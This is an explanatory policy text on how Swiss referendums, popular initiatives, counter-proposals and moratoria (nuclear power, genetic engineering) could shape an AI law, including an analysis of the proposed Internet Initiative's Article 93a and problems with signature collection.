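Past campaigns show which groups are able to collect, and the groups' interests suggest what they would object to in an AI act.

| Group | Evidence that it could collect 50,000 signatures | Probable objection to an AI act |
|---|---|---|
| Business associations | The small-business association forced a vote on the broadcasting fee in 2015 and lost by fewer than 4,000 votes | Duties to inform and document, fines |
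| Trade unions | Led the campaign against the pension reform that voters rejected in 2024 | Too little protection for employees and job applicants |
| Digital-rights groups | Launched the 2021 referendum on electronic identity with allies on the left | Weak supervision, too much freedom for police and other authorities |
| Swiss People's Party | About 725,000 voters in 2023 | New bureaucracy, commitments under an international treaty |
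| Social Democrats and Greens | About 475,000 and 255,000 voters in 2023 | Gaps in protection, weak penalties |
| Groups from the pandemic protests | Helped force the 2025 vote on electronic identity | State access to data, international rules |

Fifty thousand signatures equal about 7% of the People's Party's voters and a fifth of the Greens', which is why the Greens usually look for allies. These shares are estimates from the Federal Statistical Office's results for the 2023 election. The trade unions have several hundred thousand members, but many are foreign nationals, who cannot sign.

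Business associations could probably bargain hardest over an AI act, even though unions have more experience collecting signatures on the street. An employers' association that dislikes the act would be happy to keep the looser existing rules. A union that wants stricter rules would be threatening to defeat an act that its members prefer to having no act, so parliament would have less reason to believe the threat. If the act instead weakened an existing protection, such as the duty to tell people about automated decisions, the unions would have the stronger threat.

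Those who want stricter rules can use an initiative as a threat instead. Until the government sets the date of the vote, they can withdraw it in return for a law they like. Of the 274 initiatives in Leemann's data, 98 never reached a vote, although not all were withdrawn in exchange for a concession. An initiative requires twice as many signatures as an optional referendum. It is also a weaker threat, since voters had accepted only 26 of 234 initiatives by March 2024.

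Political opponents can also join forces. In 2025 the government consulted on new rules for the surveillance of post and telecommunications. Parties from left to right, business associations and civil society groups all rejected the draft, according to Swico, the Swiss digital industry association. The rules are an ordinance, so opponents could not threaten a referendum. If they had been a law, this coalition could easily have collected 50,000 signatures. An AI act that gave the police wide powers to use face recognition might unite the same groups.

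### Drives that fell short

In May 2026, campaigners for an initiative to make the Swiss National Bank hold Bitcoin gave up with about half of the 100,000 signatures they needed to force a vote. Their founder, Yves Bennaim, had known from the start that it was "a long shot", according to Bloomberg Law's *Bitcoin Campaign to Force SNB Holdings Has Failed, Reuters Says* (2026). A referendum needs 50,000 signatures within 100 days. The campaigners had collected about that many, but it took them well over a year, and at that pace they would have had perhaps 10,000 by the deadline.

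Having organisations on board doesn't guarantee success either. In October 2023 several groups, including Friends of the Constitution, Mass-Voll and the Pirate Party, joined members of parliament from the Swiss People's Party in launching an initiative to place the Swiss constitution above international law. After 18 months they had too few signatures, according to March-Anzeiger's *Initiative zur Stärkung der Schweizer Rechte kommt nicht zustande*. Yet in the last months of that period, the three named groups helped collect enough signatures for the referendum on electronic identity. Political movements of this size can collect 50,000 signatures, at least on a subject that angers their supporters, but may not be able to collect 100,000.

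A surveillance law is the closest parallel to an AI act that avoids a referendum. In 2016, youth parties, the Pirate Party and digital-rights activists tried to force a vote on a revised act that extended telecommunications monitoring. They fell short of the required 50,000 signatures, and the act came into force without a vote. Many of the same activists were also fighting a new intelligence service act, which went to a vote and passed. Groups with a few dozen active volunteers cannot fight every law they object to, which would matter if parliament spread its AI rules over several acts.

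### Paid collectors and forged signatures

A committee without volunteers can pay for signatures. At five francs each, 50,000 would cost 250,000 francs, which a business association could easily afford but most citizens' groups could not. Paid collection can also help a small group whose supporters are scattered across the country, so it doesn't only serve the rich. But it makes 50,000 signatures weaker evidence of broad public concern.

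Paying per signature also gives collectors a reason to cheat. In 2024 the Swiss public learned of allegations that collectors for commercial firms had invented signatures or copied personal details from one sheet to another. The Federal Chancellery said suspected cases had been accumulating since the start of that year. It began to examine even the signatures that the communes had already rejected, and it includes suspicious ones in criminal complaints. It said at the time that it had no solid evidence that any vote had taken place only because of forgeries.

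The procedure makes forgery hard to spot early. Communes check the sheets while a drive is under way and return them to the committee or the firm it has hired. The Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzlei) may not see an initiative signature until 18 months after it was written. The Chancellery says that since November 2024 it has run a nationwide monitoring system through which communes can report irregularities during the drive.

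These measures seem to be working. Federal Chancellor Viktor Rossi reported that suspected forgeries had fallen again and said he was confident that the peak had passed (Swissinfo, *Measures against Swiss 'signatures scam' appear to have an effect*). Committees can still hire firms to collect signatures because the Council of States rejected a ban on paid collection in September 2026 (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate rejects ban on commercial signature collection for referendums*, 2026).

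The stricter checks also lead communes to reject some honest people's signatures. Communes used to have some discretion over the handwriting rule, for instance if one member of a household had filled in the details for another. This discretion shrank after the scandal, because a sheet is easier to fake if somebody else has filled in everything except the signature. The Bundeskanzlei issued guidance on such cases in November 2025. People whose signature a commune rejects can appeal or sign again in the correct form, if they find out in time.

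Leuenberger (2026) reported in *Unterschriften-Bschiss* that the Foundation for Direct Democracy, which supports signature drives, believes the rules penalise the wrong people. In November 2026 the foundation estimated that communes had rejected about 10,000 signatures within a year that they would previously have accepted, according to Bernet (2026) in *Bundesrat meldet Erfolg gegen «Unterschriften-Bschiss»*. That is a fifth of the signatures a referendum needs, but the loss is spread over every drive in the country, so it would have changed the outcome only for a committee very close to the threshold. The e-ID opponents of 2025, who had about 5,300 signatures to spare, were not far above that threshold.

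### Signing online

Swiss voters cannot yet sign a federal referendum online. They can fill in a form on a platform such as WeCollect, but must then print it, sign it by hand and post it. In WeCollect's experience, only 10 to 30% of the signatures people begin online arrive on paper, according to a presentation to Parldigi (2025), a parliamentary group on digital policy. To collect the required 50,000 signatures this way, a committee needs between 167,000 and 500,000 people to start the process.

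The canton of St. Gallen has gone furthest with electronic signature collection. It presented the country's first platform in December 2025 and planned a trial from spring 2026, according to Bluewin's *St. Gallen launches pilot project for digital signature collection* (2025). The software checks each signature against the electoral register, so people cannot sign twice and signatures from invented voters don't count. Netzwoche's *St. Galler E-Collecting-Plattform geht online* (2024), which the magazine has since updated, reports that the platform is now online. Zurich's cantonal parliament has also approved trials, the Bundeskanzlei (2025) said at an online event.

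Federal trials of electronic signature collection need a change in the law on political rights. The Council of States dealt with the bill on 12 March 2026, according to the Bundeskanzlei's *E-Collecting* (2026). A later update to Netzwoche's *Gesetzliche Grundlage für E-Collecting ist bereit für die Schlussabstimmung* (2024) reported that the two chambers had settled their differences and the bill was ready for the final vote. The Chancellery is still working out how a federal system should protect the secrecy of signatures and what to do about people who don't use digital services. A trial could be kept small by limiting it to some regions or by counting electronic signatures only up to a fixed share of the total.

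The delay to the electronic identity (e-ID) also holds up the trial. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council, proposed in a motion listed by the Swiss Parliament that the trial use the e-ID's technical infrastructure, which would let the system verify who was signing. A federal trial built on the e-ID cannot start until the government is satisfied that nobody can get one with a deepfake. Anyone who obtained e-IDs in other people's names could also sign in their names, and there would be no handwriting to help detect the forgery.

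If online signing made collecting signatures as easy as halving the threshold for an initiative from 1.8% to 0.9% would, Leemann's two estimates imply between 0.9 and 1.6 more initiatives a year. Committees have submitted about three a year on average since the late 1960s, so the increase would be noticeable but not overwhelming. The figure is rough because nobody knows whether online signing would halve the effort or cut it by much more, and people who now give up when they have to print the sheet may be less committed than those who post it.

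For referendums on laws, the main change might be in parliament. Digital-rights groups have many followers online but few people to collect signatures on the street, so they would gain more than parties and unions with local branches. A group that today has a one-in-four chance of reaching 50,000 signatures might become almost certain to succeed, and lawmakers drafting an AI act would have to take its objections more seriously. But if every group could do the same, lawmakers would learn less from a successful drive about how many people cared, and they might wait for polls before offering concessions.

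Voters might also hear less about a proposal before the campaign. In Barankay's data, a signature requirement one percentage point higher was associated with turnout about two points higher, probably because collectors had to explain the matter to more people. Collecting signatures through a link in a chat group may not have the same effect.

If the number of votes rose, Parliament could raise the signature thresholds again. In 2013, more than a fifth of the National Council's members asked the government to look at ways of limiting the number of initiatives. If the referendum threshold went up to 100,000 because signing online had become easy, a group still collecting on paper would need 1,000 signatures a day.

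## Two-stage votes: from constitutional article to working law

Voters who accept an AI initiative put an article into the constitution. Companies usually don't have to change anything until parliament passes an implementing law, which opponents can challenge in an optional referendum. An initiative can start the lawmaking process when parliament has done nothing, which an optional referendum cannot do. But parliament still writes the implementing law, and the initiative's supporters may have to win a second vote to keep it.

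### Four procedures that are easily confused

Supporters of an initiative that contains a finished text need a double majority to pass the constitutional article, but opponents who collect 50,000 signatures need only a simple majority to defeat the implementing law. If they succeed, the article stays in the constitution without a law to implement it.

An initiative can also be a general request. Its sponsors describe an aim, such as making AI companies liable for serious harm, and leave the constitutional wording to parliament. If parliament agrees with the aim, it drafts an article and puts it to a vote. If parliament disagrees, voters first decide by simple majority whether they want such an article. If they do, parliament must draft one despite its opposition, and the article needs a double majority in a later vote.

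The cantons use a similar sequence to replace a whole constitution. As Ezzaini and colleagues explain, voters first decide whether a new one should be drafted, and often whether parliament or a specially elected council should draft it. They then vote on the finished text.

Voters decide on an initiative and its direct counter-proposal on the same day, so the counter-proposal does not add a second stage. The double majority also requires only one round of voting, because officials count the same ballots both nationally and by canton.

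| Procedure | How often people vote | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finished text, then an implementing law | Once on the article, and again on the law if 50,000 voters demand it | Double for the article, simple for the law |
| General request that parliament opposes | Once on the idea, once on the drafted article | Simple for the idea, double for the article |
| Initiative with a direct counter-proposal | Once, with three questions | Double for each text, with a deciding question if both pass |
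| Any constitutional change | Once, with the ballots counted in two ways | Double |

General requests are rare, probably because sponsors don't want to leave the wording to a parliament that has ignored their concern. Switzerland tried to make them more useful in February 2003, when 70% of voters approved a "general popular initiative" that would have let 100,000 citizens ask parliament to change an ordinary law instead of the constitution. Parliament then failed to find a workable procedure for it, and in September 2009, 68% of voters agreed to delete it from the constitution before anyone had been able to use it. It would have let campaigners ask for a change to the data protection law, for example, without writing AI into the constitution.

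### When voters accept both texts

Suppose an initiative would make AI companies liable for all harm their systems cause, and parliament's direct counter-proposal would make them liable only for harm they could have foreseen. On the same ballot, voters say whether they accept the initiative, whether they accept the counter-proposal, and which text should take effect if both pass.

| Question | Initiative | Counter-proposal |
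|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 54% | 60% |
| Cantonal votes in favour, out of 23 | 12.5 | 17 |
| Deciding question, share of voters | 52% | 48% |
| Deciding question, cantonal votes | 10 | 13 |

Both texts have their double majority, so the deciding question applies. On that question, most voters prefer the initiative, but most cantons prefer the counter-proposal. The constitution then requires adding each text's percentage of the popular vote to its percentage of the cantonal votes. The initiative has 52% of the popular vote and 10 of the 23 cantonal votes, or 43.5%, for a total of 95.5. The counter-proposal has 48% and 56.5%, for a total of 104.5, so it takes effect.

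Voters who reject both the initiative and the counter-proposal may still answer the deciding question. An AI company's managers who want no new liability can therefore vote no on both and then mark the counter-proposal as the lesser evil.

Voters have been able to accept both an initiative and its counter-proposal since 1987, according to About Switzerland's *The way to modern direct democracy in Switzerland* (2025), a government history of citizens' rights. Before that, a counter-proposal could defeat an initiative by splitting the vote of people who wanted change. If 35% preferred the initiative, 25% preferred the counter-proposal and 40% wanted neither, both texts failed even though 60% wanted something new. Today that 60% can vote for both, so each text could get up to 60%.

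A counter-proposal doesn't always stop an initiative that parliament opposes. In November 2010, 52.9% of voters accepted an initiative to deport foreigners convicted of certain crimes, while 45.8% accepted parliament's milder alternative on the same ballot.

### How often initiatives succeed

By the end of 2025, voters had accepted 26 of 241 initiatives, or just under 11%. They rejected all seven that came to a vote after the March 2024 count. The odds have improved over time, since voters accepted 14 of the 26 in 2002 or later.

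Sponsors can also get much of what they want by withdrawing their initiative. The glacier initiative would have written a climate target into the constitution and banned fossil fuels from 2050, with exceptions. Parliament responded with a law that contained the target and money for new heating systems, but no ban. The committee withdrew its initiative on condition that the law survived a referendum. The Swiss People's Party forced one, and in June 2023 the law passed with 59.1% of the vote.

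This conditional withdrawal protects sponsors if the counter-proposal fails. If voters had rejected the climate law, they would have voted on the initiative next. An indirect counter-proposal also helps sponsors because, as an ordinary law, it needs no majority of cantons. A campaign for AI rules with 52% support concentrated in the cities would probably lose with an initiative but could win with a law.

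### The Responsible Business Initiative and the cantons

In November 2020, 50.7% of voters accepted the Responsible Business Initiative, a majority of about 37,500 votes. It would have made companies based in Switzerland liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage by firms they control abroad. But it failed because it won only 8.5 of the 23 cantonal votes. The only earlier initiative to win the popular vote and lose the cantons was a 1955 initiative to protect tenants and consumers.

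In September 1949, an initiative to restore direct democracy, which the authorities had restricted during the Second World War, also won 50.7% of the vote, according to About Switzerland. It carried a majority of the cantons and passed.

Small cantons count for so much because Uri has one cantonal vote, the same as Zurich, which has about 35 times as many voters. An initiative fails if cantons with 11.5 votes reject it. The smallest cantons that together hold 11.5 votes have only about a fifth of Swiss voters, so in an extreme case narrow majorities in those cantons, about a tenth of the electorate, could block a change that everyone else wanted. Real results are never that lopsided, but an AI initiative that appeals mainly to city dwellers and French speakers would need well over 50% of the popular vote to be safe. The same rule applies to constitutional changes that parliament proposes,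 so it makes stricter AI rules no harder to add to the constitution than a ban on such rules.

After the initiative failed in 2020, Parliament's indirect counter-proposal came into force in its place. It requires large companies to report on human rights and the environment, and requires checks on child labour and on minerals from conflict areas. It did not create the liability that the sponsors wanted.

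They tried again with an initiative limited to large companies. The notice that opened the signature drive, Chancellerie fédérale's *Pour des grandes entreprises responsables* (2025), gave them until July 2026, and they collected enough signatures within weeks. The government again answered with an indirect counter-proposal, but this drew "little business or political support", according to Swissinfo's *Little support for Swiss government ideas on ethical business* (July 2026). The government's consultation found broad support for having a counter-proposal. Both can be true if the parties and associations wanted some alternative to the initiative but disliked this one.

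The softer bill that the government adopted in November may win over business, but it gives the sponsors less reason to withdraw their initiative. If parliament rejects the bill, voters will decide on the initiative without an alternative, and the initiative will again need a majority of cantons. A counter-proposal on AI could face the same problem, since companies may find it too strict while the initiative's supporters find it too weak.

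### How parliament diluted the immigration article

In February 2014, 50.3% of voters and a majority of the cantons accepted the Swiss People's Party's initiative against mass immigration. The new Article 121a requires Switzerland to limit immigration with annual quotas and to give Swiss citizens priority for jobs. It also gave the government three years to renegotiate treaties that conflicted with it. The main obstacle was an agreement with the EU that lets EU citizens live and work in Switzerland. The EU refused to accept quotas, and Swiss negotiators feared it would cancel other agreements if Switzerland imposed quotas anyway.

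In December 2016 parliament passed an implementing law without quotas. In occupations with high unemployment, employers must report vacancies to the public job centres first and interview suitable candidates the centres suggest, but Swiss companies can still hire whomever they like from the EU.

The People's Party called this a betrayal of the constitution, but it did not collect signatures against the law. A no vote would have removed the duty to report vacancies without introducing quotas. A small committee tried to force a referendum but failed to collect the required 50,000 signatures.

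The same could happen with AI. If voters accept an article that calls for strict rules and parliament passes a law that barely tightens the existing ones, campaigners who defeat that law will lose even the small improvement.

The sponsors also cannot ask a court to enforce the stricter standard. Article 190 of the constitution obliges the Federal Supreme Court to apply federal laws even when they conflict with the constitution, though the judges can point out the conflict. If a country copied the initiative but let its courts strike down laws, sponsors would have a much better defence against a law that diluted their proposal.

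Parliament could defend what it did in 2016 on the grounds that voters had approved the agreements with the EU several times and that the initiative had not been a vote on ending free movement. In September 2020 the People's Party put that question to voters directly, and 61.7% voted against ending it. The weak law may therefore have been closer to what most people wanted than strict quotas would have been, at least once they knew the consequences of quotas.

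Something similar had happened with the 2010 initiative to deport foreign criminals. Parliament implemented it with a clause that lets judges make exceptions in hardship cases. The People's Party had prepared a second initiative that listed the offences in detail, had no such clause, and was meant to apply without an implementing law. In February 2016, 58.9% of voters rejected it. Voters who accept a broad principle sometimes prefer a milder version when they see the details.

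Sponsors can limit dilution by writing the details into the initiative. An initiative against excessive executive pay, which 68% of voters accepted in 2013, listed the payments it banned, required an annual shareholder vote on pay and set prison terms of up to three years. The government had a year to issue the rules, and its ordinance took effect on 1 January 2014. But such detail would become outdated in an article on AI. If the article named chatbots and image generators in 2026, it might not cover what people use in 2030, and changing it would take another double majority.

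Voters can also block an article outright by rejecting its implementing law. They approved an article on maternity insurance in 1945. In 1987 and 1999 they rejected bills to introduce the insurance, and they accepted one only in 2004. Each bill gave opponents a new chance to stop the insurance, although the article never changed.

### What the Internet Initiative would require

The first initiative that could bring AI rules into the constitution is nearly ready for submission. Monney (2026), in *Initiative Internet*, reports that the committee collected 100,000 signatures in nine months, half the time allowed, and plans to hand them in on 16 December 2026. If the communes certify enough of them, a vote will follow, though perhaps not until 2030.

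Entrepreneur Guido Fluri's foundation launched the initiative. Politicians from six parties, from the Greens to the Swiss People's Party, support it, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss initiative launched for better protection of internet users*. This broad support could help it win the double majority, because the People's Party is strong in many of the small cantons that rejected the Responsible Business Initiative. However, having a few members on the committee does not commit the party to supporting the initiative.

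The text on the signature sheet, Internet-Initiative's *Zum Schutz der Grundrechte und der Demokratie im digitalen Raum* (2026), would add Article 93a to the constitution. The article would require the federal government and parliament to make rules that protect fundamental rights and democratic decisions in the digital space. These rules would have to cover communication platforms, search engines and providers that generate content with automated or AI-based systems. The remaining clauses are few and short, so parliament would have a lot left to decide.

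| Duty of providers under Article 93a | Examples of what parliament would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Protect people from violations of their fundamental rights | Which rights a private company can violate, and how much effort it owes |
| Prevent the spread of content that shows sexualised violence, or incites or glorifies violence | Whether to check content before publication or remove it after a complaint; exceptions for news and films |
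| Limit systemic risks that somebody manipulates democratic decisions, for example through disinformation or algorithmic amplification | What counts as disinformation; whether a chatbot must refuse to write fake political posts |
| Protect the population from cybercrime | Whether an AI company must watch for users who ask for help with fraud or hacking |
| Examine reports of violations free of charge, correct the problem and report publicly | Deadlines, appeals and the supervising authority |

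Providers would have to *prevent* the spread of violent content but only *limit* the risks to democratic decisions. No large platform could fully meet the duty to prevent if it were read literally, since some banned material will always get through. Parliament would probably turn it into a duty to take reasonable measures.

The AI clause most clearly covers the companies behind chatbots and image generators. It might also cover a newspaper that publishes articles written with AI. The equally authoritative French version, Internet-Initiative's *Pour la protection des droits fondamentaux et de la démocratie* (2026), refers to "tout fournisseur" ("any provider") that generates content in this way, which supports a broad reading. The clause is less clear for a company that publishes a model for others to download and run on their own computers, because the company provides the model but its users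 generate the content.

The article would not cover many AI systems. Software that ranks job applicants and face-recognition cameras in railway stations, for example, don't generate content in the ordinary sense. The article also would not require companies to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before release, unless parliament read that into the duties on fundamental rights or cybercrime. Even if voters accept the initiative, Switzerland could therefore end up with strict rules for chatbots and hardly any for AI in hiring or policing.

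### Where Article 93a could lose its force

Some demands publicly associated with the initiative are not in its text. Monney reports that the initiative would allow fines and, as a last resort, restrictions on access to a platform, and that its sponsors want technology companies to name a legal representative in Switzerland. Article 93a mentions none of these. Swissinfo reports a demand that providers analyse the risks of their services, a duty the article does not spell out. Parliament could include all of these measures in the implementing law or leave them out, since the article leaves procedures and supervision open.

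The article doesn't set a deadline, but other recent initiatives do, usually in a separate transitional clause. Bienen-Initiative's *Für die Sicherung der Bestäubung von Kultur- und Wildpflanzen durch Insekten* (2026) gives parliament four years to pass rules protecting pollinating insects. Bundesblatt's *Volksinitiative «Für eine Einschränkung von Feuerwerk»* (2026), the official text of an initiative to restrict fireworks, allows two years.

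| Initiative | Time for implementing rules | If parliament is late |
|---|---|---|
| Mass immigration, accepted in 2014 | Three years | The government issues an ordinance |
| Fireworks | Two years | No provision |
| Bees | Four years | The government issues an ordinance, valid until parliament's rules take effect |
| Internet Initiative | None | No provision |

An initiative for compulsory citizen service, which voters rejected in November 2025, also had a fallback. If parliament had missed its deadline, the government would have had three more years to issue the rules itself, according to the text in the Bundesblatt (2025).

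A fallback ordinance would matter most if voters rejected the implementing law. Under a clause like the one in the bee initiative, the government would still have to issue rules, and opponents could not force a federal vote on them. Without such a clause, parliament would have to start again with no deadline. A deadline can limit delay, but it does not ensure that the law carries out the article. The immigration article had both a deadline and a fallback, and parliament met the deadline with a law that left out the quotas it required.

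Parliament has three chances to change what happens to Article 93a. It first decides whether the initiative is valid, but only after the committee has collected the signatures (Digital Policy Alert, *Swiss Federal Chancellery published Popular Initiative for Protection of Fundamental Rights*, 2026). Opponents could argue that the initiative is invalid because cybercrime, violent videos and election manipulation are unrelated subjects. However, Parliament has declared only a handful of initiatives invalid, and all the duties in this one concern the same providers.

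Parliament can then offer a counter-proposal. The government has already consulted on a law about communication platforms and search engines, which parliament could extend to AI providers and present as an indirect counter-proposal. The initiative committee can withdraw the initiative by an absolute majority, so ten of its 18 members could accept the counter-proposal and withdraw. Most of the committee's members sit in the National Council, where they would also help write the law.

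Fluri has made such a deal before. An earlier initiative of his demanded 500 million francs for people whom the authorities had placed in homes or on farms as children, often as cheap labour. Parliament passed a law that provided 300 million, and in 2016 the committee withdrew the initiative, so the victims got the money without the risk of losing a vote.

If there is no deal and voters accept Article 93a, parliament will write the implementing law. Suppose the law covers only services with more than a million users in Switzerland, requires a yearly report from them and caps fines at 100,000 francs. Parliament could argue that this meets every clause of the article. The sponsors could challenge the law in a referendum, but winning would remove the reports and fines without replacing them. They could also start another initiative with a more detailed text.

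A stricter law would face other opponents. Business associations could collect signatures against it because of the cost, and digital-rights groups might join them if companies had to filter what people publish. In its consultation reply on the platform law, the Pirate Party (Piratenpartei, 2026) argued that platforms should not be liable for users' content at least until somebody reports it, and should then respond in proportion. Article 93a partly fits this model because it requires providers to examine reports, but a law that made them block violent content before anyone complained would not. The party has already helped to force a vote on electronic identity. If it and the business associations won a vote against the stricter law, Article 93a would remain in the constitution with no law to enforce it.

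Only one sentence of the article addresses providers directly, stating that they "are obliged" to examine reports. Someone might ask a court to apply it before parliament legislates, but that would probably fail because the reports concern breaches of duties that the state has yet to impose.

One advantage of the article's vague wording is that parliament can amend the ordinary law by simple majority when the technology changes, while the article continues to require some protection. That suits AI better than a fixed list, but it works only if a majority in parliament wants strong rules or fears that the sponsors will launch another initiative.

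### The digital security initiative

In June 2026 the association Swiss Digital Pact launched an initiative "for the digital security of Switzerland". It would add an Article 57a to the constitution with six duties for the federal government, including setting security rules for private and public organisations, protecting data and infrastructure, and teaching people basic data skills, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Neue Initiative fordert mehr digitale Sicherheit für die Schweiz*. The association, which describes itself as independent of political parties, has until 2 December 2027 to collect the signatures.

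The Internet Initiative is about what platforms and AI providers do to their users and to public debate, while the digital security initiative is about whether computer systems withstand attacks and failures. The security initiative's demands apply to a hospital or a power company as much as to an AI developer. AI is not its main subject, but security rules for all software would also apply to AI systems.

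According to Swissinfo's *Swiss people's initiative calls for digital security*, the initiative's sponsors want the government to issue effective rules and guarantee that organisations follow them. This goes further than an instruction to legislate, but Parliament would still decide how often companies are inspected and what happens to those that fail.

The government may act first. In September 2026 it ordered a draft cybersecurity law by June 2027 (Conseil fédéral, 2026). The law would set binding requirements for makers, importers and sellers of software and hardware, ban the sale of insecure products, and impose duties on hosting and cloud companies. The government is combining three instructions from parliament in the law, which it did not present as a counter-proposal. It wants to follow the EU's Cyber Resilience Act while keeping the burden on companies low.

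The law could still work like a counter-proposal. If parliament passes it before the initiative comes to a vote, opponents can say the article is no longer needed. The sponsors could answer that parliament can weaken an ordinary law at any time but cannot repeal a constitutional article without a popular vote. That answer supports a duty to have rules better than it supports any particular rule, because the article would leave the details to the same parliament.

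### Putting an alternative on the ballot

Bern and Nidwalden let citizens propose their own alternative to a challenged law. This device, which researchers call a constructive referendum, comes closest to solving the problem of a diluted implementing law. With it, campaigners could respond to an Article 93a law that capped fines at 100,000 francs by keeping the rest of the law and proposing fines of up to 3% of a company's turnover. Voters would choose between two laws instead of between a weak law and none. The stronger version would need only a majority of votes, since it would be an ordinary law. Business associations could also use the device, for instance to propose a lower cap as an alternative to a strict one.

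The old rules can still survive if voters reject both proposals. In Bern, the cantonal parliament decided to cut social assistance, and opponents proposed a law that kept the basic rates and gave more to older unemployed people. In May 2019, voters rejected both because some thought the cuts too harsh and others thought the alternative too expensive.

The device also requires a law to challenge, so people who want AI rules before parliament has passed any would still have needed an initiative. In 2000, only 34% of voters supported the initiative to introduce the device for federal laws. For now, the sponsors of the Internet Initiative must either decide in advance how much to leave to parliament or write a text that leaves less to interpret, such as a ban for a fixed number of years.

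## Moratoria by popular initiative: nuclear power and genetic engineering

A moratorium, a ban for a fixed period, gives parliament less room to dilute what voters accepted than almost any other initiative. The nuclear moratorium that passed in 1990 is two sentences long. For ten years, the authorities could not issue licences for new nuclear plants, defined as those without a federal building permit by 30 September 1986. Parliament had nothing to implement, because officials only had to stop issuing licences.

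A short text also attracts more allies. People who want to abolish a technology and people who only want to wait for better rules can sign the same initiative, and the sponsors don't have to work out supervision or fines. But a moratorium is easiest to enforce where the activity already needs a permit. Switzerland licensed reactors well before 1990 and had a law on authorising genetically modified crops before voters suspended parts of it in 2005, but it doesn't require a permit to train an AI model.

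### Nuclear power, 1984 to 2027

Switzerland's fifth and last commercial reactor started up in 1984. That September, voters rejected an initiative to ban further plants permanently, with 45% in favour. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, two more initiatives went to a vote on 23 September 1990. Voters accepted the ten-year moratorium, with 54.5% in favour and a clear majority of the cantons, but rejected the proposal to give up nuclear power altogether, which 47.1% supported.

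Nobody built a reactor during the moratorium, though probably nobody would have without it. Parliament had already agreed in 1989 to abandon the most contested project, at Kaiseraugst near Basel. The moratorium expired in 2000 and parliament did not extend it.

Opponents of nuclear power tried again on 18 May 2003. One initiative would have stopped new plants for another ten years and let voters challenge the operation of any reactor older than 40 years. It got 41.6% of the vote. The other, which would have closed the existing reactors, got 33.7%. Parliament had passed a Nuclear Energy Act that March which allowed new plants but made each general licence subject to an optional referendum before construction could begin.

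Electricity companies applied to build three new nuclear plants in 2008. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government suspended the applications and decided to phase out nuclear power as reactors reached the end of their working lives. The Greens wanted fixed closing dates, but their initiative to close every reactor after 45 years won only 45.8% of the vote in November 2016. It would have closed three of the country's five reactors in 2017.

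On 21 May 2017, 58.2% of voters accepted a new Energy Act, which the Swiss People's Party had challenged. The act promoted renewable energy and indefinitely banned new nuclear plants, but let existing ones run as long as they were safe. The ban took effect in 2018. Because it is in an ordinary law, parliament can lift it without the approval of a majority of the cantons.

Parliament has now voted to do that. In 2024, centre-right parties and business representatives launched an initiative called "Electricity for all at all times (Stop blackouts)", and the government responded with an indirect counter-proposal that removes the ban. The Council of States approved the counter-proposal by 26 votes to 12 (Bousfield, *Switzerland inches closer to reversing nuclear power plant ban*). The National Council first sent it back by 100 votes to 97 because members wanted to know who would pay for new reactors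 (World Radio Switzerland, *Parliament wants funding details on nuclear power*). The chamber later approved it by 108 to 87. Both chambers want the authorities to allow a new plant only if its financing is secure (Euronews, 2026).

In October 2026 an alliance of Social Democrats, Greens, Green Liberals and parts of the Centre party submitted more than 131,800 signatures against the counter-proposal, which would lift the ban on new nuclear power plants. This was over two and a half times the number required. They argue that new reactors would draw money away from renewable energy. Supporters of the counter-proposal point out that Switzerland imports about a fifth of its electricity in winter, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). The vote will take place on 28 February 2027. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power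 in February 2027* reports that the initiative's committee is happy with the counter-proposal. If voters reject it, the ban will stay, and the initiative could still go to a vote unless the committee has withdrawn it for good.

The dispute is about an option, since nobody has concrete plans to build a reactor, according to Fakti.bg's *The return of the atom*.

### Genetic engineering, 1992 to 2030

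The first vote on genetic engineering, in May 1992, was about regulation rather than a ban. A majority of 73.8% accepted a constitutional article that instructed the federal government to regulate genetic engineering and reproductive medicine. Parliament had written the article as a counter-proposal to a consumer magazine's initiative, which the magazine then withdrew.

Six years later, campaigners proposed a much broader initiative that would have banned genetically modified animals, any release of modified organisms into the environment, and patents on modified animals and plants. Medical researchers rely on modified mice, so universities and the drug industry campaigned hard against it. On 7 June 1998, two thirds of voters rejected the initiative.

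The next initiative demanded that Swiss farming stay free of genetic engineering for five years, and did not restrict medicine. On 27 November 2005 it won 55.7% of the vote and every canton, according to the campaign group Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei (2025). By then, according to the review *Towards social acceptability of genome-edited plants in industrialised countries*, Swiss farm policy had been moving towards less intensive methods since the late 1990s, and many people saw modified crops as a symbol of industrial farming.

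The article banned the import and sale of genetically modified seeds and plants for use in farming, gardening or forestry, and of genetically modified animals meant for food production. It took effect at once, but its wording needed interpreting. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021), it was unclear whether "free of genetic engineering" covered animal feed, and the government assumed that it did not.

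Parliament has since extended the ban five times:

| Year of decision | New end date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | November 2013 | To wait for research results |
| 2013 | November 2017 | Public scepticism, and a selling point for Swiss farmers |
| 2017 | December 2021 | The same |
| 2021 | December 2025 | Open questions about new breeding techniques |
| 2025 | December 2030 | The law on those techniques was late |

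Voters approved the first five years of the ban, and Parliament added the other 20 by amending the Gene Technology Act. Opponents of the ban could have challenged each extension in a referendum, but none went to a vote.

In 2012 the law professor Rainer Schweizer warned that a "long-term" moratorium would be incompatible with the constitution (Hofmann 2012, *Wenig Risiken und Nutzen mit Gen-Pflanzen*). Article 190 would have prevented the Federal Supreme Court from striking down the extensions on that ground.

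### What the research programme found

The moratorium exempted research, including outdoor trials, partly so that Switzerland could learn about the risks before the ban ended. In December 2005 the government commissioned a 12-million-franc national research programme, known by its German abbreviation NFP 59. Scientists carried out 30 projects between 2007 and 2011. Eleven dealt with environmental risks from wheat, maize and strawberries, according to TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk, say scientists*. Demonstrators damaged some field trials.

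NFP 59's summary for the public, *Grüne Gentechnik in der Schweiz*, reports that the researchers found no environmental risks specific to genetic engineering. They concluded that farms with and without modified crops could operate side by side in Switzerland, but that the modified crops then on the market would bring Swiss farmers little profit. They also advised the authorities to assess the risks of each plant rather than of the method used to breed it.

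When researchers sold bread at market stalls, about 20% of customers chose the loaf made from genetically modified maize, and more did so when it was cheaper. In a survey, over 80% of respondents wanted to be able to choose.

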